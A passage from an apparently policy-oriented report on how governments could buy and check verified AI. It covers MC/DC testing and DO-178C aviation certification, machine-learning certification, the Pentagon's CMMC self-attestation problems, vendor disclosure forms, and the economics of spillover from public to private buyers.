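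Level A adds *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC). *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* (Chilenski and Miller, 1994) defines it as running the code to show that each condition in a decision independently and correctly affects the outcome.

Verifysoft's *Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), a page by a seller of testing tools, uses the decision "(A or B) and C". Suppose the relief agency's checker lets a truck onto a bridge if the truck is under the load limit (A) or an engineer has signed a waiver (B), and the bridge's record is current (C). Two tests, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false, are enough to make each condition and the whole decision true once and false once. But a program that mistakenly used "A or B or C" would also pass both tests, and it would let an overloaded truck with no waiver onto the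 bridge because the record was current. MC/DC requires at least four tests for this decision.

| Test | Under the limit (A) | Waiver (B) | Record current (C) | Truck may cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | No |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 2 and 3 only in B, and tests 1 and 4 only in C, and the outcome changes within each pair. Test 2 exposes the faulty program. According to LDRA, another seller of testing tools, a decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2^n. For six conditions, the minimum is 7 tests instead of 64.

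The smaller set can miss errors. If the programmer had written "A or B, but not both", all four tests would still pass, but the checker would stop a lightly loaded truck that had a waiver. Engineers would need another test with all three conditions true, or a proof that covers all eight combinations.

### Proofs in place of some tests

DO-333, a supplement RTCA published alongside DO-178C, lets developers use formal analysis to meet some objectives they would otherwise meet by testing. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false, and the developer must justify every assumption. Where proofs replace tests, the developer must also show that the requirements are complete and that the code does nothing beyond them. Some tests on the real hardware are still required.

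In *DO-333 case studies*, Cofer and Miller applied three kinds of formal analysis to a two-channel flight guidance system: theorem proving; model checking, which searches a system's possible states for a violation; and abstract interpretation, which calculates safe limits on what a program can do. They wanted to show what evidence each method could supply and did not attempt a complete certification. Airbus had already gone further, replacing some tests of small software units with proofs on its A380 airliner.

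DO-333 allows proofs but does not require them. A company can reach Level A through reviews and tests alone, so aviation is mostly a precedent for paying for disciplined engineering. The Orange Book's A1 class required more use of formal methods than airliner certification does.

### What the evidence costs

Nobody appears to have published a measured comparison of what the same software costs with and without Level A certification. Consultancies publish percentages, but they sell help with compliance and seldom release the underlying project records, so an agency shouldn't base a budget on their figures.

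The evidence from engineers is mostly opinion. *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst of NASA and Veerhusen of the avionics maker Rockwell Collins, describes an industry survey in which many developers said they believed that the MC/DC requirement was difficult and its cost "exorbitant". Hayhurst and Veerhusen blamed some of the difficulty on how little had been published about the method, so some of the early cost was probably due to inexperience. With colleagues from Boeing and the FAA, they also wrote *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (2001).

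In 2000, Arnaud Dupuy and Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported on tests of a scientific satellite's attitude-control software. MC/DC testing took about 40 percent of the total testing time and found important errors that tests based on the satellite's functions had missed. This was a single project outside aviation, and the figure leaves out the requirements, reviews and documents also needed for Level A.

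*Practical Uses of Formal Methods in Development of Airborne Software*, a 2016 SAE paper, suggests that proofs could reduce the cost of verification by replacing conventional tests. Because these savings are only potential, the agency has better cost data from the LOCK and seL4 projects than from civil aviation.

The figure is missing partly because airlines cannot legally buy an uncertified version of the same flight-control computer, so nobody needs to price the difference. An agency buying verified AI does need to price it, because the agency must explain why it is paying more than the price of products that other customers use every day.

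### Why airlines pay

U.S. law bars anyone from operating a civil aircraft in air commerce without an airworthiness certificate. The European Union has a similar rule, and the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation requires a certificate for international flights. The FAA accepts DO-178C, which is not itself a law, as one way to show that software is fit for its purpose. Manufacturers nearly always follow it because regulators know how to assess the results.

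A *legal mandate* like aircraft certification applies to every seller and customer. An airline can't save money by buying a plane without the safety evidence, and neither Airbus nor Boeing can undercut the other by leaving it out. A *purchasing condition* applies only to companies that want a particular contract. A seller can decline to bid and keep its other customers, and the buyer can drop the condition after seeing the price, as agencies did with the Orange Book.

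Airlines behave differently when a feature is optional. Boeing sold an optional indicator for the 737 MAX that showed pilots the angle at which the wings met the air, and most airlines didn't buy it. Because of a software error, an alert that warned when the two angle sensors disagreed worked only on aircraft with the indicator. The two aircraft that crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, had neither the indicator nor a working alert. The indicator might not have prevented the crashes, and Boeing hadn't presented it as essential, but the FAA required a working alert before the 737 MAX could return to service.

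The crashes also exposed a weakness in the certification method. A flight-control function called MCAS pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing's safety analysis had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. The flaw was in the requirements, which the software met, so more testing of the code against them would not have fixed it. A government that bought AI by risk class would depend just as heavily on whoever assigned the class, and sellers have an incentive to seek a low one.

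### Military buyers

Military aircraft don't need civil certificates, so military purchasing comes closer to testing what buyers can achieve without a civil regulator. Each U.S. service judges the airworthiness of its own aircraft, using criteria from a Pentagon handbook that it can adapt to each programme. The Pentagon's system-safety standard also lets officials accept known risks, but more serious risks need approval from more senior officials. Civil regulators grant exemptions too, but an airline can't approve its own.

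The U.S. military services tend to buy civil-certified equipment when a suitable civil aircraft exists. The Army chose an FAA-certified helicopter, the UH-72 Lakota, for noncombat work. The Air Force required FAA certification for the KC-46 tanker, which Boeing developed from its 767 airliner. The buyer gets shared spare parts, easier access to civil airspace, and certification evidence already partly paid for by civil customers.

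Government buyers depart from civil rules when a mission has no civil equivalent, when they need the aircraft quickly, or when compliance would reveal sensitive information. The Air Force itself approved the KC-46's military functions. In January 2019 it accepted the first aircraft despite serious flaws in the camera system that operators use to guide the refuelling boom, but kept the right to withhold up to $28 million per aircraft until Boeing fixed them. Later that year the FAA let government aircraft on sensitive missions switch off the transmitters that broadcast their position.

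In 1995 the UK Ministry of Defence ordered eight Chinook Mk3 helicopters from Boeing, at a cost of about £259 million. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, later found that the contract didn't require Boeing to hand over the software code and documents that British officials needed to judge airworthiness. Boeing delivered what the ministry had ordered, but the officials couldn't confirm that the cockpit software was safe, so they restricted the helicopters to flying above 500 feet in clear weather. The ministry kept them out of service for years and eventually decided to fit an older type of cockpit.

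The relief agency could make the same mistake by ordering a "verified" planner without ordering the proof, the specification and the right to recheck them. Once paid, the seller could charge whatever it liked for the missing documents or refuse to supply them.

These military cases show that a government can buy certified products when civil law has already created suppliers, and that it must order the certification evidence along with the product. None of them shows that purchasing alone can create an industry that produces such evidence. The entire civil aviation industry pays for it year after year, but only under a law that stops competitors from leaving it out.

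### Machine learning in aircraft

Even with that law, regulators don't yet have a finished method for certifying machine learning. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) is a draft standard from two aerospace standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. They identify three gaps. Engineers normally design from written requirements, but a machine-learning model gets its behaviour from data. People can't directly understand the resulting design. Under DO-178C, engineers are also expected to trace a design's low-level details to a requirement, which nobody can do for these models.

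The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning proposes "learning assurance", under which developers would define the conditions in which a model may operate, show that their data represents those conditions, and show that the trained model performs well enough on data it hasn't seen. The paper is guidance for applicants, not a binding rule, but EASA has already applied its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular design.

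The guidance limits how critical a learned component may be. EASA said it would initially accept supervised learning, in which a model trains on labelled examples, only below Levels A and B. It would accept unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, only at Level D. It cited limited operating experience and said methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels weren't yet available. Proofs about small networks, such as those for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system, may eventually help with some of these objectives. The guidance covers only models that developers freeze before approval, not systems that keep learning in flight.

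The draft standard from SAE and EUROCAE has similar limits. It covers only supervised learning with a frozen model, up to Level C on aircraft. For air traffic systems on the ground, it goes one assurance level higher than EASA's paper. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The two bodies were aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's page for the responsible working group, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A report on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, should follow in mid-2027.

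EASA also published its first regulatory proposal for AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) reported plans for a second proposal in 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the agency was moving toward separate requirements for particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has separately proposed a third issue of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present. The comment period closed on 12 August, and EASA mentioned no change to the limits on criticality in its announcement.

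EASA's first AI approvals will probably be for systems that warn pilots. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected runway-overrun alerts first and traffic detection next. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA's AI programme manager thought a traffic-detection system might be certified early in 2026. Neither forecast shows that EASA went on to grant a certificate.

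The FAA is less specific about levels. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, it separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes in use, and proposes to gain experience with lower-risk applications first. Ryan's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026) reports that the two regulators agreed in June 2026 to hold regular leadership reviews of their work on approval routes and flight-deck automation. Neither has finished general guidance for using machine learning at Level A or B.

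If the relief agency used aviation's severity classes, a bridge collapse that killed a truck's crew would count as at least hazardous. Software that could cause it would need Level B, and EASA's current guidance doesn't allow a learned planner to act alone at that level. The agency's checker is conventional software, so its developer could aim for Level B or higher by established methods. The ban on learning in operation would also be easier to follow, because the agency would have to freeze only the checker.

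## Who would check the seller's claim?

An airline doesn't have to judge the evidence for its flight software, because a regulator does that before the aircraft may fly. A relief agency buying a truck planner has no such regulator, so it has to check the seller's claim itself, pay somebody else to check it, or take the seller's word.

For years the Pentagon relied on contractors' own claims about their cybersecurity, and it learned that many of those claims were wrong. It then spent six years preparing a system of outside checks, but suspended the main part in July 2026, four months before it was due to start.

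### A promise in a contract clause

Defence contractors keep sensitive but unclassified government information, such as engineering drawings, on their own computers. A contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires them to protect this information and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. To comply, a contractor must put in place 110 security controls listed by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. One control is multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

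The duty became mandatory in 2017. At first, contractors only had to attest that they were secure, according to *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker 2024), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

Contractors reported 248 cyber incidents between March 2015 and June 2018, and the secretary of defense asked for an audit. NDIA's *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019) explains that the inspector general's team selected 26 contractors but could assess only nine. Those nine did not consistently use controls such as multifactor authentication. Inside Defense reported that the military services and defense agencies had no process for checking this.

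Nine companies are too few to show how common the problem was, but a later survey found a similar problem. Schoemaker cites this 2022 survey of 300 defence suppliers, in which 70 percent claimed to comply and only 13 percent met the minimum requirements. If those figures are right, at least four out of five claims were wrong. Some suppliers may have lied, but others had probably misread a long technical list that nobody went through with them.

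### From self-attestation to certification

After the audit, the Pentagon began to grade its confidence in each supplier's claim as low for a self-assessment, medium for a Pentagon review of the supplier's security plan, and high for an on-site inspection. Suppliers also had to report a score from −203 to 110, where 110 means full compliance.

In 2020 the Pentagon introduced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which would require suppliers to pass an assessment before they could win a contract. Frank Kendall, who later became Air Force secretary, objected that private assessors would decide who could bid, which he considered the government's job. After hundreds of public comments, the Pentagon cut the number of suppliers that would need an outside audit from about 221,000 to about 78,000.

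| Level | What the contractor must do | Who was meant to check | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards for ordinary contract information | The contractor | In force |
| 2 | All 110 NIST controls, to protect sensitive unclassified information | An accredited private assessor every three years, in most cases | Self-assessment in force, outside assessment suspended |
| 3 | Further controls against advanced attackers | Government assessors | Suspended |

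The Pentagon began phasing in the programme in November 2025 with self-assessments. Outside certification at Level 2 was to begin on 10 November 2026, and a third phase was to follow a year later.

In its draft rule, the Pentagon estimated that a self-assessment would cost a company about $14,300 a year, and an outside assessment and certification about $37,000. For 80,000 companies, the difference of $22,700 adds up to about $1.8 billion a year. The whole programme would cost about $4 billion a year, apparently paid by suppliers, while the Pentagon would spend about $10 million.

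These estimates leave out the cost of putting the controls in place, which can be much larger. The head of a five-person company told a congressional hearing in November that he had received a quote of just under $200,000 for preparation, the assessor and any repairs needed to pass, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. The federal Small Business Administration has cited compliance costs of nearly $600,000 for individual companies.

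There were also too few assessors. In March 2026, GAO warned that the Pentagon had not planned for a shortage (Smith (2026), *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout*). In December 2025 there were 92 authorised assessor organisations for about 80,000 contractors. By May 2026 there were 103, and one industry executive estimated that about 1 percent of the companies that needed Level 2 certification had it (Host (2026), *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*). To assess 80,000 companies every three years, each of the 103 would have to complete about five assessments a week.

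On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase of CMMC and set up a task force to review the programme. It said the rules placed "significant and often prohibitive burdens" on contractors, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026). More than 1,100 responses came in, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). That is unsurprising, since contractors would have paid for the assessments.

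A 3 September memo required contracting officers to remove third-party assessment requirements from contracts. The task force outlined short- and medium-term steps in late October (Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026)), but the pause was still in place at the November hearing. The 110 controls still apply, and a senior official at each contractor must affirm every year that the company complies. The Pentagon can still send its own assessors, but for most contractors it is again relying on self-assessment.

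### Penalties for a false claim

Even if nobody checks a seller's claim in advance, the government can punish a false one. The False Claims Act lets it recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from a company that makes a false claim for payment knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money.

The defence contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in January 2021, close to the maximum. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its score was really −142, according to the Justice Department. The company did not promptly correct the score and later agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case.

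The threat of such a payment may not be enough to deter cheating. Suppose a company could save $600,000 by ignoring the controls and would pay $4.6 million if caught. Based on those amounts alone, it would come out ahead on average if its chance of getting caught were below about 13 percent. Companies also risk their reputation and future contracts, so the true threshold is lower, but a company that expects no inspection may still take the chance.

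Enforcement is also slow. In November 2026, ILC Dover and a sister company agreed to pay $13 million without admitting liability. The government alleged that consultants had warned of dozens of missing controls as early as November 2018, eight years earlier. The case began with a lawsuit by the company's former director of cybersecurity, who will receive $2.35 million (Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026)).

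Planner vendors selling to a federal agency would face the same law, but the agency would have to get specific claims from them. A court can compare a score of 104 with a list of 110 controls. It would have much more trouble judging "our planner is safe", because a vendor could sincerely believe this and still be wrong. A better claim for a contract would be "We tested this version on 3,000 simulated mornings, including 500 flood mornings, and it overloaded no truck", because an engineer at the company would know if somebody had left out the flood mornings.

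### A blueprint for AI

Schoemaker treats the cybersecurity rules as a blueprint for AI. He recommends sorting AI systems by risk and paying for audits only where the risk justifies them. He points out that the 2024 White House rules imposed the same minimum practices on an AI-guided factory sorting arm and an AI-guided missile seeker.

An outside audit of a truck planner could be worth the price. If the audit cost $22,700 a year more than self-assessment, as it does for contractors, and an accident cost $20 million, the audit would cover its extra cost by lowering the yearly chance of an accident by about 0.11 percentage points.

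He also thinks AI audits may be easier to manage than CMMC, because an auditor could examine one product instead of a company's whole network. The government already uses this approach for cloud services under its FedRAMP programme. A private auditor assesses the service and writes a report, and a government official decides whether agencies may use it, which answers Kendall's objection.

The Pentagon's experience is also a warning about the buyer's own staff. Suppliers had to protect the information starting in 2017, but the Pentagon didn't adopt instructions and yearly training for its own employees until 2020. In 2023, its inspector general found that employees still weren't consistently completing the training.

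The history looks more discouraging now than when Schoemaker was writing, two years before the suspension. The Pentagon ran short of assessors even though the list of 110 controls was public years in advance. No comparable list exists for AI, and an assessment of an AI model would go out of date in much less than three years. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, wants even the cybersecurity programme to depend less on assessments at a single point in time.

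### What AI sellers disclose

State and local governments already ask AI vendors to describe their own products. Many use the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions written by the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public-sector organisations. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies, for *Disclosure or Marketing?*. Two researchers scored the forms from 1 to 3 on how much they disclosed.

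Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score for this. On training data, 22 got the lowest score. One vendor wrote that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods". On performance, 21 forms gave no results, though 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy. Some vendors gave a number but not the data behind it, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None of them reported a test on a public dataset, so an agency couldn't repeat any of the tests or fairly compare two products.

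The interviews help explain why. The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable registry, so vendors treated them partly as advertising. They also worried that competitors would use public-records laws to get their technical details. Many vendors build on another company's model and don't know what data it was trained on. Some officials weren't looking for technical detail either, and one said she didn't care about the programming as long as the product solved the problem.

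The sample is small and covers only vendors that chose to fill in a public form. Kuehnert and colleagues also worked closely with the coalition, though this doesn't seem to have softened their conclusions. They measured how much vendors disclosed but did not test whether it was true, so the study doesn't show how many claims were false. They recommend using the forms to start a conversation and adding audits, pilots or tests before relying on the product. An agency could ask for test records in a confidential version of the form, which would remove one of the vendors' reasons for leaving them out.

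### Checklists without experts

More detailed questions help only if someone can judge the answers. In *AI Procurement Checklists*, Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024) examined Canada's rules for automated decisions and a World Economic Forum guide to buying AI, and spoke with officials who had seen them in use in Canada, Brazil and Singapore. They concluded that the technical parts need an AI expert, much as a preflight checklist needs a pilot, and that governments have too few of them.

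A Harvard research group was asked to find ways for a vendor to satisfy the World Economic Forum guide while defeating its purpose. In one example, a vendor selling software to prioritise vaccinations lists the age, sex, race and insurance status of the patients in its training data. A purchasing officer sees that the list matches the local population and asks nothing further, but an expert would ask how many of the patients had weak immune systems or worked on the front line.

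A planner vendor could do the same with bridges. It could show that its training data covered every district, road type and season. An official might not think to ask how many of the bridges had recently been under water.

Some purchases never go through the checklist. One city tested AI cameras that recorded parking in a neighbourhood with a history of heavy policing, under a contract too small to trigger the full purchasing process. Another government bought a welfare case management system without realising that AI would decide the order in which caseworkers saw the cases. Governments with expert units could give each purchase some attention because they were buying only a few AI systems a year, but Zick and colleagues doubt that this will work as purchases increase.

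### Who could verify in 2026

The U.S. government's main body for testing advanced AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In August 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that give it access to major new models before and after release. Congress had allowed up to $10 million for it that year, which would pay for a year of outside cybersecurity assessments for about 270 contractors at the Pentagon's estimated price.

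The UK's AI Security Institute has had more money. It grew out of a task force that the British government started in 2023 with £100 million, and it tests leading models with the developers' cooperation.

Both institutes focus on the most capable general-purpose models and on severe dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Their findings could help an agency choose the model inside its planner, but wouldn't show whether the planner respects bridge limits. Neither institute certifies products at an agency's request.

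Private bodies could check sellers' claims. Fathom, an American nonprofit, has promoted *independent verification organisations*, which a government would license to check AI products against agreed safety outcomes. Developers would volunteer for the checks, and those that passed would get some protection if they were sued over harm. This would give sellers a reason to pay for verification even without a purchasing rule. But verifiers that compete for developers' business may be tempted to go easy on them, so the scheme would work only if the government were willing to withdraw licences from lax verifiers.

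In September 2026 six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising internal controls and an external auditor. The Associated Press reported that President Trump described it as a way for the companies to "self-police". An auditor of internal controls would mainly examine whether a company follows its own procedures, not whether a particular product is safe.

### What a proof changes

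With a proof, much of this work no longer requires scarce experts. Suppose the seller delivers the source code of the agency's checker with a machine-checked proof that the checker never releases a plan that breaks the rules on bridges and shelters. An engineer working for the agency can recheck the claim in four steps.

1. Compare the statement the seller proved with the formal rules in the tender.
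2. Print the list of assumptions behind the proof, which common proof tools can do, and reject any that the tender didn't allow, such as "no route crosses more than five bridges".
3. Run the proof checker on the agency's own computer.
4. Build the program from the source code and install that copy, so that the seller can't substitute a different one.

The engineer can do all this without visiting the seller. The third step usually takes a computer minutes or hours, and the agency can repeat it whenever the seller changes the checker. Other agencies could do the same without waiting for an assessor. A bug in the proof checker could let a false proof through, but many people use and examine the same few proof checkers, and the agency could run a second one.

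People still have to decide whether the rules and the map are right. Suppose the formal rule is that a truck's weight may not exceed a bridge's limit, but whoever wrote it defined "weight" as the weight of the cargo. An 8-tonne truck carrying 9 tonnes of water weighs 17 tonnes. The checker would approve it for a bridge with a 15-tonne limit because 9 is less than 15, and the proof would be valid.

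A specialist might catch the mistake by reading the definition, but the agency's dispatchers can catch it without knowing any logic. They can write 20 plans by hand, including ten that any experienced dispatcher would reject, and run them through the checker. If it accepts the 17-tonne truck, the rule is wrong. This kind of test can expose misunderstandings but can't show that none remain.

An inspector needs to check the map, but the proof reduces the work because the checker records how close each crossing came to the bridge's limit. If a 14-tonne truck uses a bridge with a recorded limit of 15 tonnes, the crossing would be unsafe if that limit were too high by little more than one tonne. If the recorded limit were 40 tonnes, the error would have to be more than 26 tonnes. Suppose the map has 400 bridges and trucks come within 10 percent of the limit on 30 of them. Two engineers who each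 inspect five bridges a day could check those 30 in three days, while checking all 400 would take 40.

A flood can weaken a bridge by far more than 10 percent, so afterward the engineers would have to inspect every flooded bridge on a planned route, whatever its margin.

| Part of the claim | How to check it | Who can do it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checker follows the formal rules | Rerun the proof | An engineer with a computer | After each change to the checker |
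| The formal rules mean what the agency intended | Read the definitions and try plans that should fail | A specialist together with dispatchers | When the rules change |
| The map matches the bridges | Inspect them, starting with the smallest margins | The roads department | Regularly, and after each flood |
| The stock records match the shelves | Make surprise counts | Staff from another shelter | Every week or so |
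| Drivers receive only accepted plans | Compare drivers' instructions with the checker's log and try to bypass it | An outside security tester | Before launch, then at intervals |

Only the check in the first row takes little effort to repeat. The others need people who know about bridges, shelters or computer security, whom many relief agencies can already find or borrow from another department. None of these people has to be an expert on neural networks.

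The agency should also consider who supplies the map. If the seller does, the agency is again relying on the seller's word. If the roads department does, the seller can't skew the map in favor of its own product, but the department may be reluctant to admit that it hasn't inspected a bridge in years. The agency could require a date and an engineer's name beside every limit.

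## Would public demand change what private buyers get?

Once the relief agency has rechecked the proof, its own trucks are safer, but freight companies and supermarkets that buy routing software may still get a planner without a guarantee. A *spillover* is a change in what private buyers get or choose because of a public buyer's requirement. Governments have credited their purchases with spillovers in computer chips, green buildings and office computers, sometimes correctly. Spillovers depend heavily on whether a seller finds it cheaper to sell everyone the same product or to keep a separate one for the government.

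### The seller's choice

A simple model shows how this works. It is an illustration, not an established result in economics, and all its amounts are per year.

A seller earns R from private buyers. It could also earn G from the government, including any premium, if it had a verified version. Both figures are after the cost of serving the customers. Verification costs F. Once the seller has paid F, it has two options:

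- It can sell the verified version to everyone. Private revenue then falls by a share δ, because some customers dislike a slower or more cautious product, so the seller loses δR.
- It can keep the ordinary version for private buyers and maintain the verified one for the government, at an extra cost D.

The seller will choose the cheaper option, so it enters the government market if

G > F + min(D, δR).

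If it enters, private buyers get the verified version only if

δR < D, which means δ < D / R.

Suppose a seller earns $50 billion from private buyers (R) and $1 billion from government (G), and keeping two versions costs $50 million (D). The seller will keep two versions if selling the verified one to everyone would reduce private revenue by more than 0.1 percent, or $50 million. At 1 percent, the loss would be $500 million, so private buyers would see no change. At 0.05 percent, the loss would be only $25 million, so everyone would get the verified version.

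The second condition does not include G, so a government that doubled its budget for verified AI could bring in a seller that would otherwise have stayed out, but it wouldn't change which version that seller gave to private customers. A large private market also makes spillover less likely, because the same percentage loss in that market costs the seller more.

| Seller | R | G | δ | D | Highest F at which it enters | Private buyers get |
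|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI laboratory | $50 billion | $1 billion | 1% | $50 million | $950 million | Ordinary version |
| AI laboratory | $50 billion | $1 billion | 0.05% | $50 million | $975 million | Verified version |
| AI laboratory, smaller contract | $50 billion | $100 million | 1% | $50 million | $50 million | Ordinary version |
| Routing software company | $20 million | $1 million | 1% | $400,000 | $800,000 | Verified version |

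The routing company can lose up to 2 percent of its private revenue before a second version becomes more profitable. A specialist firm is therefore a better candidate for spillover than a leading laboratory, even though its contract is a thousandth of the size.

δ is the hardest number to estimate, and it can be negative. In the earlier example, the checker's rejections made the truck plans cost about $70,000 a year more. A freight company with similar operations that paid $500,000 for its planner might want 14 percent off the price to accept the checker. But the checker also avoided $400,000 a year in expected accident losses. If the company bore more than 17.5 percent of those losses itself, through lawsuits and wrecked trucks, the checker would save it money and it might pay extra. If it bore less than that because the losses fell on other people who used the bridge, it would prefer the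 planner without the checker.

Public demand can also change what private buyers get when δ is negative. Suppose private buyers would pay 1 percent more for a verified version, but verification costs more than that extra revenue. No seller would pay for verification without the government contract, so the contract gives private buyers a version they already preferred.

The model leaves out three things. Sellers may learn to verify more cheaply, so F can fall after the first contract. They can also ship one version with a switch, which makes both D and δ small but lets private customers turn the protection off. δ also depends on competitors, because a customer who dislikes the verified version can leave only if another seller offers an ordinary one. A law that applied to every seller would remove that choice, as such laws do for airliners.

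### How large a customer is the government?

$50 billion in private revenue is realistic for the leading AI companies. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion. Axios reported in late September, also citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's was near $70 billion. Annualized revenue scales revenue from a recent period up to a full year, so it overstates what a fast-growing company earned in the past year.

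The $1 billion for G is generous. The Pentagon capped its 2025 awards to frontier AI companies at $200 million each, according to a FedScoop opinion article, *The government is buying AI by the token. It should buy results*. Anthropic's award covered two years, so it was worth at most about $100 million a year, or 0.15 percent of $65 billion. Brookings Institution researchers counted about $675 million in federal commitments to AI contracts across all suppliers in August 2023. Spending has almost certainly grown since then. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that agencies more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024. A reliable total is hard to find because agencies often buy AI as part of larger software and service contracts.

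The government has also been paying far less than private customers. Under GSA's OneGov programme, which negotiates prices for all agencies together, the best-known AI companies offered their products almost free.

| Company | Introductory price | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency, to the end of September 2026 | Half-price tokens until the end of 2028, with no platform fee or minimum order |
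| Anthropic | $1, to the end of October 2026 | 40 percent off tokens, with no minimum order |
| Google | $0.47 per agency for a year, to 15 November 2026 | The same offer, extended to 28 February 2027 |

FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* quoted Birgit Smeltzer of GSA in August saying that prices would "eventually increase". In November, GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, said that agencies had relied heavily on trial periods and discounts and would now have to pay full price. ExecutiveGov reported that he expected federal AI use to slow over the next eight to ten months. But the largest suppliers were still discounting. OpenAI and Anthropic had already replaced their offers with large discounts, and Google extended its own offer again that month (Will 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

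The OpenAI agreement gives a rough idea of how much money is at stake. FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* reports that more than a million government employees had access to ChatGPT, and that OpenAI was waiving a monthly licence fee of $15 per user. For a million users, the fee would be $180 million a year, about a quarter of one percent of OpenAI's reported revenue. Agencies also pay for tokens, so OpenAI may eventually earn much more.

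These discounts make it hard to offer a premium. Suppose the government now pays half of list price for a model and agrees to pay 25 percent more for a verified one. It would still pay only 62.5 percent of list price, and the seller would earn less on each verified token than on an ordinary one sold to a private customer at list price. GSA claimed in August that the AI offers alone had saved $1.4 billion. Its negotiators usually aim to save money, so an agency that wanted to pay more for safety would be asking them to do the opposite.

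Yet small contracts have won large concessions, such as Anthropic's retreat on most of its usage limits. The model can explain this, because changing a contract term costs a seller little, so F was close to zero. Government business also brings prestige and a chance to win permanent customers, which may be why companies accepted $1. Those benefits are unlikely to justify hundreds of millions of dollars of verification work.

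Large AI companies also already maintain government versions of their products. OpenAI and xAI entered the market with product suites for government (FedScoop, *GSA's OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*). Anthropic's $1 offer covered its business product and a separate Claude for Government (ExecutiveGov, *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement*, 2026). GSA (2025) announced that agencies using xAI's Grok could upgrade to versions that matched federal and defence security levels.

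These companies have therefore already paid much of D. Suppose adding a verified component to an existing government version cost $5 million a year instead of $50 million. A company with $50 billion in private revenue would then add the component to its other products only if that cost it less than $5 million a year, or 0.01 percent of that revenue. When a government asks for its own secure version, the seller can more easily keep selling the ordinary one to everyone else.

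### When public buying displaces private buying

Public demand can also reduce what private buyers get. Marron (1997), in *Buying Green*, analyses governments that favour environmentally better products even when these cost more. If each additional unit costs more to produce than the last, government orders raise the price and private buyers buy less, which he calls crowding out. If the cost per unit falls as production grows, private purchases can instead rise and reinforce the government's.

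A textbook calculation shows how much displacement to expect. Suppose private companies buy 100 software proofs a year and the government orders 10 more. If a 1 percent price rise makes suppliers produce 1 percent more and private customers buy 1 percent less, the price has to rise by 5 percent. Private customers then buy five fewer, so the government's ten orders add only five proofs. If suppliers respond four times as strongly, the price rises by 2 percent and the government displaces only two. In general, the share of the first government orders that comes at private buyers' expense is

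E_d / (E_s + E_d),

where E_s and E_d are the percentages by which supply rises and private demand falls when the price goes up by 1 percent.

A finished proof is easy to copy, so government use doesn't leave less for anyone else. The people who write specifications and check proofs are scarcer, and the Pentagon's shortage of cybersecurity assessors shows how slowly this kind of profession can grow. If every agency demanded proofs in the same year, banks and hospitals that wanted verified software might wait longer or pay more. AI systems that write proofs should make it easier to increase supply when demand rises.

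Marron also notes that when the government stops buying a product, its price may fall, leading private customers to buy more of it. Total production can go up or down, and he concludes that green purchasing can sometimes increase environmental harm. Similarly, if agencies switched to verified planners, ordinary planners could become cheaper for everyone else. This seems unlikely to matter much while federal agencies are such a small part of the market.

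### Green buildings in California

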